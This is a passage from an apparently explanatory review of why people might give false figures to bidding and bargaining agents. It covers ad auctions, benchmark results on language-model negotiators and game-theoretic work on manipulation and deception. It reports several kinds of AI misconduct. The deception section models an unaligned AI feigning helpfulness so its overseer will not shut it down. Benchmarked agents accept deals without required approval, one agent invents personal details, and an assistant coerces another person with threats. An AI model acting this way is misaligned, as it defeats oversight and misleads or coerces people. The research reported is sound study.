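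An advertiser may also gain by reporting a looser target if her agent is too simple. Li and colleagues describe a second-price auction in which each agent just bids its advertiser's target. Suppose one advertiser will pay up to an average of 4 per sale, and her rivals have targets of 5, 2 and 1. All four compete for the first ad space, but only she and the rival with a target of 1 compete for the second. Each space brings the winner one sale. If she is honest, she wins only the second space and pays 1. If she reports a target above 5, she wins both and pays 5 and 1, an average of 3, which is within her true limit. A better agent would have bid enough to win both when given her true target.

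Li and colleagues proved that a platform can remove the incentive to misreport by making the average cost equal to the target each advertiser reports, provided a higher target never brings fewer sales. An advertiser who exaggerates then pays more than her true limit, and one who understates may lose sales. The drawback is that she never pays less than the target she reports. If she wants profit instead of sales, the platform also needs to know what a sale is worth to her.

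Liaw and Zhu (2025) argue in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* that Alimohammadi and colleagues' test is too strict, because it compares the worst result of an honest report with the best result of a lie. An honest report that can lead to two different results would fail this comparison even against itself.

Liaw and Zhu propose two weaker tests. In the first, a cautious advertiser compares the worst result of honesty with the worst result of lying. In the second, an optimistic advertiser compares the best results of each. Second-price auctions pass both tests for advertisers with cost targets, so neither kind of advertiser gains by reporting a stricter target. Liaw and Zhu proved this for any number of advertisers if agents can bid separately on each space, and for two advertisers if each agent uses a single multiple for all spaces.

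The proof for separate bids relies on equilibria in which the winner of each space bids infinitely high to keep everyone else out, which real agents are unlikely to do. The proof for two advertisers uses more ordinary behaviour. If an agent can no longer keep all its ad spaces and meet the stricter target, it gives them up one at a time, starting with the lowest value relative to price, until it meets the target.

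These results don't cover budgets, or advertisers who consider how likely each outcome is. Reporting a stricter target might make a good outcome more likely without changing the best or worst possible outcome, and an advertiser who knew this would still have a reason to lie.

### Giving the losing agent something to learn from

Eva's agent kept making low bids because it never won. Aggarwal and colleagues propose adding some randomness so that every agent has a reason to bid its full value. For example, the seller could occasionally pick one of the two bidders at random, draw a price between 0 and 1, and sell at that price if the chosen agent has bid at least as much. If the space is worth $v$ to a user, a bid of $b$ then earns an average of

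$$vb-\frac{b^2}{2},$$

which is highest when $b=v$. The same reasoning made honesty best for the traveller who had to report before she knew the fares. When the seller picks Eva, a bid of 0.5 earns her 0.125 on average, and a bid of 0.25 earns only 0.094. Her agent therefore gradually learns to bid 0.5. If Dan declares 1, he now pays about 0.5 in the ordinary auctions and loses money.

Aggarwal and colleagues proved that if the seller adds suitable randomness to the auction rules, the most a user can gain by lying to a mean-based agent shrinks towards zero as the number of auctions grows. The seller can use less randomness when there are more auctions, so the rules stay close to those of an ordinary second-price auction.

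The random sales sometimes give the space to the wrong person or leave it unsold. If the seller uses the same rules throughout $T$ auctions, the revenue lost, compared with honest bidding in a second-price auction, grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. If the seller starts with random sales and then switches to second-price auctions at a time fixed in advance, the loss grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million auctions, ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the loss from about 32,000 to about 1,000.

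This remedy is for users like Dan and Eva, who want profit and report a value. It leaves open what advertisers with budgets or cost targets should report.

### Agents that pay each other

Users could also influence a rival's agent openly, by paying it. Kolumbus and colleagues studied agents that can send each other money during the auctions. In a second-price auction, the agent with the highest value could pay each of the others a tiny amount whenever they bid zero. The other agents would have lost anyway, so they learn to bid zero. The first agent then wins for almost nothing, and the seller's revenue falls to zero.

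Payments also lower prices in first-price auctions with two bidders. Suppose the space is worth 1 to one user and 0.5 to the other. Without payments, the first user wins at a price of about 0.5, which leaves her 0.5 and the other user nothing. If her agent pays the other agent 0.25 each time that agent bids zero, she earns about 0.56 and the other user earns 0.25. The seller's revenue drops from 0.5 to about 0.1. Some value is also lost, because the second user, who values the space less, now wins about 18% of the auctions.

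Payments between agents are a poor remedy for lying. They give users another way to change what rival agents do, mostly at the seller's expense, and Kolumbus and colleagues assume that each agent already knows its user's true value. The researchers also point out that competition law restricts payments between rival companies, while the rules for payments between learning agents are much less clear.

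### Do advertisers lie to their bidders?

A search found no field studies of how often advertisers misstate their values, budgets or cost targets. The claim that they do so is based on proofs, worked examples and simulations.

Some of the models' assumptions have better support. Kolumbus and Nisan cite studies of large auction datasets in which advertisers' bids were broadly consistent with low-regret learning. Li and Tang cite evidence from Google's ad exchange that advertisers limit what they will pay relative to what they get back. Neither finding shows whether advertisers give their agents honest figures.

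Lying would be hard to detect in a platform's records. An advertiser who lowers her target from 5 to 4 may be trying to change how rival agents bid, or she may have decided that a sale is worth less to her. She may also arrive at a false target without knowing any of this theory, by trying several figures and keeping the one that brings the most sales at a cost she can accept.

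## People who send language-model agents to bargain for them

Unlike bidding software, which takes a number from an advertiser and returns bids, a language-model agent takes instructions in ordinary sentences and then talks to the other side. What it says can give the person it represents new reasons to mislead it, even if it is trying to get her the best deal.

The most sensitive thing a person tells her bargaining agent is her *reservation price*, the worst price she would accept. She might misstate it because the agent could reveal it or settle too early, or because the agent refuses to lie for her but will repeat a falsehood it believes.

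Suppose Nora is selling a bicycle and would accept as little as €200. The buyer's maximum is equally likely to fall anywhere between €200 and €300. Her agent keeps her limit private, names one price and sticks to it. If she says her limit is $r$, the agent picks the price $p$ that maximises $(p-r)(300-p)$, which is halfway between $r$ and 300. If she is honest, it asks €250 and sells half the time, so her average gain over €200 is €25, counting a failed sale as zero. If she claims a limit of €240, it asks €270 and sells 30% of the time, so her average gain falls to €21. She therefore does best to tell this agent the truth.

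### Agents that reveal the limit

Now suppose the agent lets the limit slip, and the buyer offers exactly that figure and refuses to go higher. An honest Nora gains nothing. If she claims a limit of $r$, she gains $r-200$ whenever the buyer can afford it, which averages

$$\frac{(r-200)(300-r)}{100}.$$

This peaks at €25 when she claims €250, which is as much as she would have earned by telling a discreet agent the truth. Like the false costs that firms gave their agents, her lie works as a commitment, so it succeeds even if the buyer suspects it.

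If the agent leaks with probability $\ell$ and otherwise names its own price, her best claim is

$$r = 200+\frac{200\,\ell}{1+3\ell}.$$

| Chance of a leak | Best claim | Average gain if honest | Average gain with the best claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €204 | €24.50 | €24.54 |
| 20% | €225 | €20.00 | €22.50 |
| 80% | €247 | €5.00 | €23.82 |

The lowest and highest of these chances come from real models. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as negotiators over refunds, bills, deposits and second-hand sales. Each model played 1,435 scenarios against a scripted opponent. Depending on the model, the agent stated its principal's limit in 2% to 80% of scenarios. The models agreed to terms worse than that limit much less often, in 1% to 26% of scenarios. In one case, an internet provider had offered a $140 credit to a customer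 whose limit was $145. Her agent asked for $165 but added that she would complain to the regulator unless they agreed on at least $145, and she got $145.

Liu also measured how much stating the limit worsens the deal, on a scale where 0 is a deal exactly at the limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful agent could get. A careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70, but it averaged 0 when it followed the same strategy and stated its limit. Liu then added a similar statement to the first message sent by each of two language models. When both versions reached a deal and the original had kept the limit secret, the added statement lowered the score by about 0.3.

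These are worst-case costs, because the script exploits every limit it detects. Liu cites evidence that today's language models often fail to exploit a known limit. If buyers exploited only a quarter of the leaks from the most talkative model, Nora's best claim would fall from €247 to €225. Liu did not test frontier commercial models, and ran the open models with little or no extended reasoning.

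In a real market, one agent's disclosure of its principal's budget did little harm. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees each received $100 to spend, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their Claude agents then traded without consulting them. One agent advertised that its principal had up to $100 for the right bicycle. A seller's agent asked for $75, and they agreed on $65. But everyone in the market had the same budget, so the seller may have learned little from the advertisement.

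Two agents might also truthfully tell each other their principals' limits and split the difference. In an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), people wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated with one another. Erlei and Meub (2026) summarise the experiment in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* and say that "fair splits" were common.

If agents split the difference between stated limits, their principals are playing the bargaining game that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed in 1983. Sellers in this game overstate their limits and buyers understate theirs, according to the summary in Yang and Nyarko's *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026). Suppose each side's true limit is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €100. In the best-known equilibrium, a seller with limit $c$ claims $2c/3+25$, and a buyer with limit $v$ claims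 $2v/3+25/3$. A seller who would take as little as €30 therefore claims €45, while a buyer who would pay up to €50 claims about €42, and they make no deal. Honest briefings would have produced a sale at €40, and each side would have gained €10. In this equilibrium, people trade only if the buyer's true limit is at least €25 above the seller's.

### Training agents to keep a secret

Telling an agent to be loyal may not be enough. Liu tried several remedies on one model. Neither a checklist of its duties nor software that blocked unauthorised agreements significantly changed how often it served its principal faithfully. More elaborate instructions reduced breaches but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%.

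Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, changed the training instead. They had found that even GPT-5.5, a commercial model, disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints in a rental negotiation. In their method, a second language model plays the other side. It sees only the conversation, and it tries to reconstruct the principal's private facts from the agent's reply. A judge then scores the reply for its progress on the task, $U$, and for leakage, $L$, which is the share of the private facts that the opponent recovered, weighted by how sensitive they are. The agent's reward is

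$$U-\tfrac{1}{2}L.$$

After this training, models with 8 billion parameters leaked 31 to 44 percentage points less in single replies. Their scores for progress on the task also rose by up to 11 points.

The reward still allows a reply that leaks a secret to score higher than one that doesn't. Suppose a renter has two private facts, her budget with a weight of 3 and her deadline with a weight of 2. A reply that makes full progress but reveals the budget has a leakage of 0.6 and earns 0.70. A reply that reveals nothing but makes only two thirds of the possible progress earns 0.67. The judge is meant to lower the progress score of a reply that weakens the renter's position, which could reverse the order. But a renter who cares far more about keeping her budget secret than the weight used in training reflects could still have a reason to misstate it to her agent.

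The risk of a leak also grows over a conversation. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of revealing the limit in each reply, it has a 40% chance of revealing it within ten replies. In Nora's case, that would justify a claim of about €236.

### Agents that settle too early

An agent can keep the seller's limit secret and still get a poor price. Suppose Nora's agent accepts the first offer that meets her limit. The buyer opens at €210 and adds €10 after each refusal, up to a maximum that the agent doesn't know. If Nora reports her true limit of €200, the agent sells at €210 and she gains €10. If she claims a limit of €250, she gains €50 if the buyer can go that high and nothing otherwise. She gains more on average by lying if the chance that the buyer can reach €250 is more than one in five. With the range of buyers above, that chance is better than even.

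Nora could get the same price honestly by separating her limit from her target. Liu's agents receive two figures, one they may accept on their own and a lower one they must never go below. They have to ask before accepting anything in between. Nora could tell her agent to accept €250 or more and to check with her before taking less. She could then give her real limit or not mention it at all. This works only if the agent asks, and the models in the benchmark accepted a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of scenarios.

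Liu's results suggest that weak bargaining is a real problem. The best language model reached agreements in 82% of scenarios, as often as the careful rule-based agent, but averaged 0.32 on the scale where that agent averaged 0.70. Leaks can explain little of this gap, because the model revealed its principal's limit in only 2% of scenarios. A customer who exaggerated her limit would fix only part of the problem, since her agent would refuse the company's offer but not necessarily escalate. When a company claimed that its offer was final, the model took the complaint to a higher level only 56% of the time, although it always had that option.

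Language models sometimes take longer to settle than they should. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models. The models took an average of 2.98 rounds, while rational negotiators would in theory need 1.25. In 19.2% of their negotiations, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties, which the strongest models never did. A firm with a weak agent might overstate its limit as a safety margin, but Liang and Xu recommend having software check the profit on each contract.

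They also found that a principal can gain by changing how patient her agent is. In these negotiations, a deal loses value with every round of delay, and each agent learns from its prompt how much. That figure accounted for 90% of the variation the experiment could explain in how the agents divided the gains.

The reason to deceive one's own agent is clearest in the alternating-offers model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. If both sides lose 10% of the deal's value with each round, the side that makes the first offer gets 53% of it. If that side loses only 5% per round while the other still loses 10%, the first side gets 69%. The two sides agree immediately in either case, so a person who really loses 10% would gain from an agent that acts as if the loss were 5%, provided the other side knows the agent will act that way.

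Both agents in Liang and Xu's experiment knew the patience figures, so a firm could choose whichever figure suited it without deceiving its agent. The best figure depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, so more patience was not always better.

### The honest agent as carrier of a lie

Better agents would remove both of these motives, because they wouldn't reveal the user's limit or settle for it. If they also refuse to lie, they give the user a third motive to deceive them.

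Suppose half of all sellers won't go below €260, because they have another offer at that price, and the other half, including Nora, would take as little as €200. The buyer would pay up to €300 and makes one final offer, which the seller accepts or refuses herself. If the buyer knows nothing about this seller, offering €200 succeeds half the time and gains the buyer €50 on average. Offering €260 always succeeds but gains only €40. The buyer therefore offers €200, and Nora gains nothing.

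If Nora's agent says her limit is €260 and the buyer believes it, the buyer offers €260 and she gains €60. An honest agent that knows her true limit won't say this. But if she tells the agent her limit is €260, it will say so sincerely.

Tough bargaining can't replace the lie that the seller has another offer, because the buyer has the last word. Discretion doesn't help either, because if the agents of sellers with other offers mention them, the buyer can infer from an agent's silence that its seller has none. Of the three motives, only this one remains when the agent is discreet, tough and honest, along with the motive to use a false figure as a commitment.

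The agent's honesty also makes the lie valuable, because a buyer may well trust an agent that never knowingly lies but has no reason to believe one that says whatever its principal asks. That trust has a limit, as it did when students could pose as teachers. If more than two thirds of the sellers without another offer lie to their agents, buyers do best to ignore the agent's claim and offer €200.

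Deceiving an agent is different from asking it to cheat. Nora could tell her agent, "Say I won't go below €260, although I would." She would be honest with the agent about her preferences but would be asking it to lie. The agent could refuse, and if it agreed, it would still know enough to advise her to take €240. If she convinced the agent that her limit really was €260, it couldn't refuse to take part in the deception, and it would advise her to turn €240 down. Once agents refuse to cheat, a principal who wants to mislead a buyer has to deceive her agent instead of asking it to cheat.

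Project Deal contains a harmless example of the open kind. An employee called Rowan asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. While bargaining over the bicycle, the agent told the seller it was a humble cowpoke without much money, although it had already advertised a budget of $100. The agent was playing the part Rowan gave it, so he had not deceived it, and the seller probably wasn't fooled.

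Agents can also say false things unprompted. Another Claude agent in the same market excused a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the agent was playing the role of a person online. The more often agents invent such details, the less a buyer should trust any of their claims, and the less Nora gains by planting a false one.

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, gives agents duties of their own. Liu's benchmark draws on five of these duties: loyalty, obedience, confidentiality, candour and diligence. Liu defines candour to include making no false factual claims on the principal's behalf. The published scores don't cover false claims to the other side. A check that compared the agent's messages only with its briefing would miss Nora's lie, because the messages would match the briefing.

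An agent could protect its reputation by asking to see the other offer before mentioning it. It could also say "Nora tells me that her limit is €260", which is true whatever her limit is and shows the buyer where the figure came from. A written offer would work better for honest sellers, because buyers could tell them apart from dishonest ones. But Nora would have no evidence to show for a limit that depends only on how much she likes her bicycle.

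### Agents that never speak to the other side

All three motives depend on the agent dealing with the other party. If it only advises its principal in private, it can't leak her limit, concede on her behalf or repeat her claims, so misinforming it would only make its advice worse.

People also seem to prefer getting advice from a language model to having it bargain for them. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own ideas, and a delegate could take the turn for them. Players decided on each turn whether to use the help. The adviser was the favourite of 44% of players, and the delegate was the favourite of 19%.

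Yet only access to the delegate significantly raised a group's total gains. The model's proposals created more joint value than people's own in all three games, but players who had an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored the model's proposals. Players who didn't use the delegate gained 21.6% more because other people used it. So in this game, the kind of help that gives people the least reason to lie to an AI also left more of the possible gains unrealised. The experimenters assigned the chips' values to the players, so the results don't show whether people would have described their own wishes honestly.

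Another option is to consult an AI only after the parties have agreed on a price. Yang and Nyarko asked 344 people to negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs. In half the pairs, after the two reached a deal, a language model interviewed each of them confidentially and proposed a revised version. The new deal replaced the old one only if both accepted. Participants adopted the proposal 87% of the time, and they rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who had no such help.

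Secrecy is more useful to a bargainer before the price is agreed than after. A buyer who urgently needs the domain should hide her deadline during price negotiations, because the seller could use it to hold out for more. Once they have agreed on a price, she can safely reveal the deadline, and may discover that the seller wants a quick sale too. Yang and Nyarko cite a procurement experiment with a similar pattern, in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer would value most. 42% of suppliers recommended that location when doing so could lower the price they received, compared with 94% of winning suppliers after the auction had set the price.

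People can still have some reason to exaggerate. Suppose the seller could also help move the buyer's website, which would cost her €10 and be worth €80 to the buyer. If the AI proposes a fee halfway between her stated cost and the buyer's value, she receives €45 if she is honest and €65 if she claims a cost of €50. In the experiment, the proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms, so there was little opportunity to gain from this kind of exaggeration.

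### Do people lie to these agents?

To choose the best lie, Nora would have to know how her agent behaves. A claim of €247 is best if the agent leaks 80% of the time, but it lowers her average gain from €25 to about €19.50 if the agent never leaks.

Project Deal suggests that people are bad at judging how well an agent has bargained for them. Anthropic ran a market four times in which agents traded for the same participants, and in two of the runs it gave each person either a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Across items that sold more than once, Opus got about $2.70 more as a seller and paid about $2.50 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. But people rated the fairness of their deals almost identically with either model. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of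 those two runs and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results from Haiku.

The information people give an agent may matter more than the bargaining style they request. Some participants in Project Deal told Claude to bargain hard, while one asked it to be nice because he would be dealing with colleagues. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but their asking prices were about $26 higher on average. After accounting for that difference, Anthropic found no significant effect from the aggressive instructions. This doesn't show that inflating an asking price raises the sale price, because those sellers may have owned better things.

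Imas, Lee and Misra found that instructions had a stronger effect. In their experiment, people's personalities influenced how their agents negotiated, and the results varied more than when people bargained for themselves. An agent can therefore reflect much of its principal's character even when she hasn't misled it about anything.

None of these experiments shows whether, or how often, people gave their agents false limits. Project Deal participants were asked for prices in interviews, but Anthropic describes no separate measure of what the items were worth to their owners. For language-model agents, the incentive to misreport is a prediction from models like Nora's.

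Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) came closer to the comparison that would settle this. Employees each gave away a book, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent agents to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books themselves, which let Anthropic check how well the agents judged their tastes. The agents put 61% of the pairs in the same order as the employees did, compared with about half for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the participants. The lack of information seems to result from the short conversation rather than from deception, since someone who wants a good book has little reason to mislead the agent choosing it.

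Yang and Nyarko's design could provide a more direct test. Their participants received confidential instructions about their interests and then described those interests to an AI that had not seen the instructions. Comparing the descriptions with the instructions would show what people held back or changed. If some participants were interviewed before bargaining over the price and others afterwards, the difference between the groups would show how much of the distortion was strategic.

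## Two human-AI teams, and what a multi-agent analysis needs

Nora herself chose what to tell her bargaining agent, but when two human-AI teams share an environment, one team may also be able to control what the other team's human says. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives an example in which an assistant silences the other team's human. Ward (2022) also published an informal summary under the same title.

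### The vaccine game

Two people, Mia and Tom, each have an assistant that makes vaccines during a pandemic. There are two types of vaccine, and the payoffs follow the paperclips and staples game. Each person's reward, which their assistant shares, is

$$R = \theta N_1 + (1-\theta)N_2,$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of each type that the two teams make between them. Only Mia knows her own $\theta$, and only Tom knows his. Each of them says which type they prefer, and everyone hears both statements. Each assistant then makes either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. Mia's assistant can also commit itself to destroying all the vaccines unless Tom does what it demands.

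Suppose Mia's $\theta$ is 0.8, and Tom's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If Tom says he prefers type one, his assistant makes 90 of type one, which are worth 72 to Mia. If he says he prefers type two, it makes 90 of type two, which are worth 18 to her, so the average is 45. If he says nothing, his assistant does best to make 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her. Mia's assistant therefore gains 5 on average by silencing Tom, and the gain is the same whatever Mia's $\theta$ is.

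Tom does best to give in, because otherwise he gets no vaccines. If his $\theta$ is 0.2, his own assistant's batch is worth 50 to him instead of 72. Both assistants are perfectly loyal in this game. Tom keeps his assistant ignorant because Mia's has given him a reason to, and a more loyal assistant would not help him.

Ward calls this a *manipulation incentive*, which is a type of *influence incentive*. At a Nash equilibrium, an agent has an influence incentive over something that would have turned out differently if the agent had not played a best response, no matter how the other players then adjusted. An influence incentive over another player's action is a manipulation incentive if the influence makes that player worse off, and a *cooperation incentive* if it makes them better off. The definition of manipulation doesn't require anyone to lie, so it covers threats and poisoning. It also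 seems to cover the firm that understated its costs so that its rival's agent would produce less.

### Why coerced answers reveal nothing

Mia's assistant might try to do better by forcing Tom to say he prefers type one. If Tom's assistant believed him, it would make 90 of type one, worth 72 to Mia. But if it knows about the threat, it should ignore what he says.

Ward proves a general version of this. Suppose a manipulator can make a target behave in any way the manipulator likes, and the behaviour it chooses doesn't depend on what the target wants. Then nobody can learn anything about the target's preferences by watching the target, because the observer sees only the behaviour the manipulator chose, which by assumption would have been the same whatever the target wanted.

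Ward adds that manipulation need not take place, because it is enough that the observer doesn't know whether it has. This is true if the aim is to identify the target's preferences with certainty, but an observer who suspects manipulation can still learn something about them. Suppose Tom's assistant thinks there is a probability $q$ that someone forced him to say "type one", and that he would otherwise have told the truth. After hearing "type one", it should assign a probability of $1/(1+q)$ to his statement being true, which is 83% if $q$ is 0.2. Making 90 of type one is still its best choice unless $q$ is above 7/11, or about 64%.

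The second assumption also matters because, if some people are harder to coerce than others, the manipulator may not bother with them. An observer who knows this can learn from how each person behaves.

### Assuming that people want similar things

Ward and colleagues propose that assistants should assume all humans have similar preferences, which they call the *shared value prior*. Mia's assistant could then learn something about Mia from Tom's statement, so it would have a reason to listen to him. In the vaccine game, this means assuming that Mia's and Tom's values of $\theta$ differ by less than some small number $\epsilon$, and the proposal works if $\epsilon$ is at most 1/18.

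As in the paperclips game, the mixture is the best choice when $\theta$ lies between 4/9 and 5/9. If Mia and Tom name different types, one has a $\theta$ above 1/2 and the other has a $\theta$ below 1/2. Both values must then lie within 1/18 of 1/2, which is the same range, so the mixture is best for both.

Suppose Mia's $\theta$ is 0.53 and Tom's is 0.48, and both assistants use the shared value prior. If both people speak, they disagree, so each assistant makes 50 of each type and Mia gets 100. If Mia's assistant silences Tom, both assistants hear only that she prefers type one, so together they make 180 of it and she gets 95.4. If Tom would have agreed with her, silencing him changes nothing. Her assistant therefore never gains by silencing him and sometimes loses.

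The loss is small on average. If Tom's $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere within 1/18 of Mia's, they disagree in about one case in 36. Listening to Tom then adds about 0.2 to an average reward of about 135, so a slight benefit from elsewhere could make manipulation worthwhile again.

The shared value prior can also give the humans a reason to misreport. Suppose everyone knows that the two values differ by at most 0.02, and Mia's is 0.53. Tom must then prefer type one too, so if both are honest, the assistants make 180 of type one and Mia gets 95.4. If she says "type two" and Tom honestly says "type one", the assistants conclude that both people are close to indifferent and make the mixture, which is worth 100 to each of them. Her misreport is closer to teaching than to deceiving. But if Tom also says "type two", the assistants make only type two and Mia gets 84.6. Letting people say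 "about equal" would remove the problem.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in a comment on Ward's summary that the proposal is a temporary solution at best. He argued that once an assistant has learned as much as it can about its own human's preferences, it no longer has a reason to listen to the other human and may start manipulating him. Shah was also wary of making an assistant assume something that might be false, especially for a temporary benefit.

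Ward replied that the post had already acknowledged both problems. Assistants might stay uncertain for longer if the humans were unsure of their own preferences, or if the model allowed preferences to change with time and context. Ward was unsure about endorsing the shared value prior, but thought it was the right type of solution because it is an assumption about the training environment that encourages cooperation. Ward had struggled to think of a more robust solution.

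The vaccine game suggests that Shah's second worry is the more serious. If the two values lie within 1/18 of each other, Mia can never gain more than 5 from a change in what Tom's assistant makes, even when her own assistant knows her $\theta$ exactly. But if that assumption is false, Tom's $\theta$ could be anything, and her assistant knows that hers is 0.8, then silencing Tom gains her 11 on average instead of 5, because his assistant wrongly treats her statement as evidence of what he wants.

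Ward and colleagues list other drawbacks. An assistant that wants to learn from Tom could have a reason to threaten him, because whether he gives in may be informative. It might also interrogate him to extract as much information as possible.

### When influence counts as deception

Mia's assistant threatens Tom but doesn't deceive him. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) uses *multi-agent influence models* to separate deception from other kinds of influence. Each model starts with a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs. An arrow into a decision shows what the player sees before choosing, and the other arrows show what affects what. The model adds probabilities and payoff values to this diagram.

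Suppose a signaller $S$ may know some fact $V$ that affects what a target $T$ should do. At a Nash equilibrium, $S$ has an incentive to deceive $T$ about $V$ if three conditions hold:

1. $S$ has an incentive to influence $T$'s decision.
2. $S$ would have no such incentive if $T$ could see $V$ directly.
3. $T$ acts differently from how $T$ would have acted after seeing $V$.

Adding one arrow to the diagram, from $V$ to $T$'s decision, tests the second condition. If the incentive then disappears, $S$ was influencing $T$ only through what $T$ knew about $V$.

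In the paper's main example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned with a human or not, and only the system knows which. The system chooses whether to help people, and the human then decides whether to shut it down. An unaligned system loses 2 points by helping and 20 if the human shuts it down. The human gains 1 point for shutting down an unaligned system or keeping an aligned one, and loses 1 otherwise.

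In one equilibrium, the system always helps and the human shuts down only systems that don't, so she never shuts anything down and averages 0. If she could see whether the system was aligned, she would make the right choice every time and get 1, and the system couldn't influence her. All three conditions hold, so the system has an incentive to deceive her. This equilibrium depends on the even odds. If more than half of all systems were unaligned, she would do best to shut down a system even if it always helped, so helping would no longer protect it.

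The same test applies when the human is the signaller. A student who poses as a teacher influences the tutoring assistant only because it can't see who she is, and it gives her solutions it would otherwise refuse. She therefore has an incentive to deceive it.

The definition is very broad. In the paperclips game, a human with certain preferences didn't teach the robot to make the mixture. The robot would have acted differently if it had seen $\theta$, so on a strict reading she has an incentive to deceive it, even though they share a payoff. Ward and colleagues say the definition also covers an AI system that reports a diamond's position in coordinates too precise for a human to understand, although it is only trying to be accurate. They regard this breadth as useful for safety guarantees, since a system that passes the test is not deceptive in any of these ways. However, they planned to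 distinguish intended deception from side effects.

Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Tom Everitt did so in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate the newer definition. $S$ deceives $T$ about a claim if $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision, $T$ believes the claim and it is false, and $S$ does not believe that it is true. Both belief and intention have behavioural tests:

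- An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had seen that the claim was true, and would act differently if it had seen that the claim was false.
- An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the other policy would be just as good.

The student meets the test for intention, because she would have been just as happy to tell the truth if the assistant were certain to give her the solutions. Tom's case depends on the exact threat. Suppose Mia's assistant will destroy the vaccines unless Tom says "type one". He would have to say it even if his own assistant were certain to make type one, so misleading his assistant is a side effect. If the threat instead depends on what his assistant makes, he misleads his assistant on purpose.

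Researchers still disagree about how much intention should matter in defining deception. *AI Deception* (2025) defines it by effects alone, as a signal that systematically causes false beliefs that benefit the sender. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that such definitions are useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a system behaved as it did. The distinction between effects and intention also matters for people, since an advertiser who finds her cost target by trial and error may mislead her bidding agent without meaning to.

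### Loyal agents that work badly together

Mia's and Tom's assistants are loyal, yet Tom loses more from the threat than Mia gains. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes two problems that can arise when people delegate to agents. A *control* problem arises when an agent fails to act as its principal would want, and a *cooperation* problem arises when agents fail to work well together.

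In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway (A) and a beachfront road (B). The cars' payoffs depend on speed and comfort, but the passengers have their own preferences.

| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get 2 and 3. The first car has a control problem, because its passenger would rather see the beach. If both cars shared their passengers' payoffs, they could settle on B and A, which would give the passengers 4 and 6. The cars also have a cooperation problem, since they get 6 in total by sharing the motorway but could get 8 by splitting up.

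Sourbut and colleagues divide each problem into alignment and capability, which gives four measures:

- *Individual alignment* compares an agent's preferences with its principal's, ignoring differences of scale. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are opposite.
- *Individual capability* is the share of the available payoff that an agent achieves, given what the others do.
- *Collective alignment* measures how similar the agents' preferences are to one another.
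- *Collective capability* measures how far the agents get beyond their worst equilibrium towards the best total they could reach.

They proved that perfect control can still lead to an outcome almost as bad as possible. Suppose two loyal and fully rational agents can each hold back or push. Their principals get 100 each if both agents hold back and 1 each if both push. If only one agent pushes, its principal gets 101 and the other principal gets 0. Each agent does better for its principal by pushing, whatever the other agent does, so both push and their principals get 1 each.

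Agents with perfect control and perfect collective capability are only guaranteed to reach an outcome where no principal can be made better off without making another worse off. They may still fail to maximise the principals' total payoff, because they may give the wrong weight to how strongly each principal feels. If agents learn those weights from what principals report, a principal has a reason to exaggerate how much she cares, as some raters did when they trained a shared model.

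Principals take no actions in a delegation game, so they can't lie. Adding a first stage in which they report to their agents would produce the user-agent meta-game. A low score for individual alignment would then be ambiguous. The firm that tells its agent a false cost ends up with an agent whose goals differ from its own, but against an honest rival it earns more than it would by telling the truth. An outside observer might see a control problem, even though the firm created the misalignment on purpose.

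### Eight things to specify

Whether a person should lie to her assistant depends on details that a model may leave unstated. A full analysis has to answer eight questions.

1. Who holds which private preferences, and what do the others believe about them?
2. How does each assistant learn, and what does it assume about people? An assistant that discounts every request rewards exaggeration, while one that takes requests literally punishes it.
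3. Who sees which reports, or can work them out from what the assistants do?
4. Who can commit to a course of action, and do the others know about it?
5. How does the system combine conflicting preferences? People exaggerate to an average but may have no reason to exaggerate to a median.
6. What does a lie cost the person who tells it?
7. Can anyone change the preferences themselves, and if so, which preferences count?
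8. Which equilibrium do people expect, if there are several?

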